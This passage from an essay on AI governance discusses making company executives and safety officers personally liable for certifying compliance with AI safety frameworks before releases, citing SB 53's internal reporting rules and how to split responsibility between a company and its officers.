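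A similar rule for AI could require the chief executive and the officer in charge of a safety framework to certify before each release that the company had followed it. They would remain liable after leaving, so an executive planning to leave next year would have more reason to care about the outcome. It would also be harder for them to blame a committee. SB 53 already takes a small step in this direction. Every quarter, companies must share reports from their anonymous internal channel with the officers and directors who aren't accused in them, which makes it harder for leaders to claim that nobody told them.

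A company might appoint someone expendable to sign. If Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer alone were liable, for instance, the chief executive could press for a release and let a colleague bear the risk. Personal liability could also make officers reluctant to ask questions whose answers might incriminate them, much as Karnofsky thought the threat of a long pause discouraged staff from finding a high risk. Making the company liable for what its employees collectively know would reduce this problem, because the company couldn't escape a penalty by keeping its leaders ignorant.

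It makes sense to divide responsibility between a company and its officers. The company should answer for whether its monitoring works, because that depends on budgets and routines that no single officer controls. An officer should answer for the truth of any statement she signs, because she can refuse to sign it. The division matters less when one person, such as Elon Musk, controls the company and could change both the statement and the budget.
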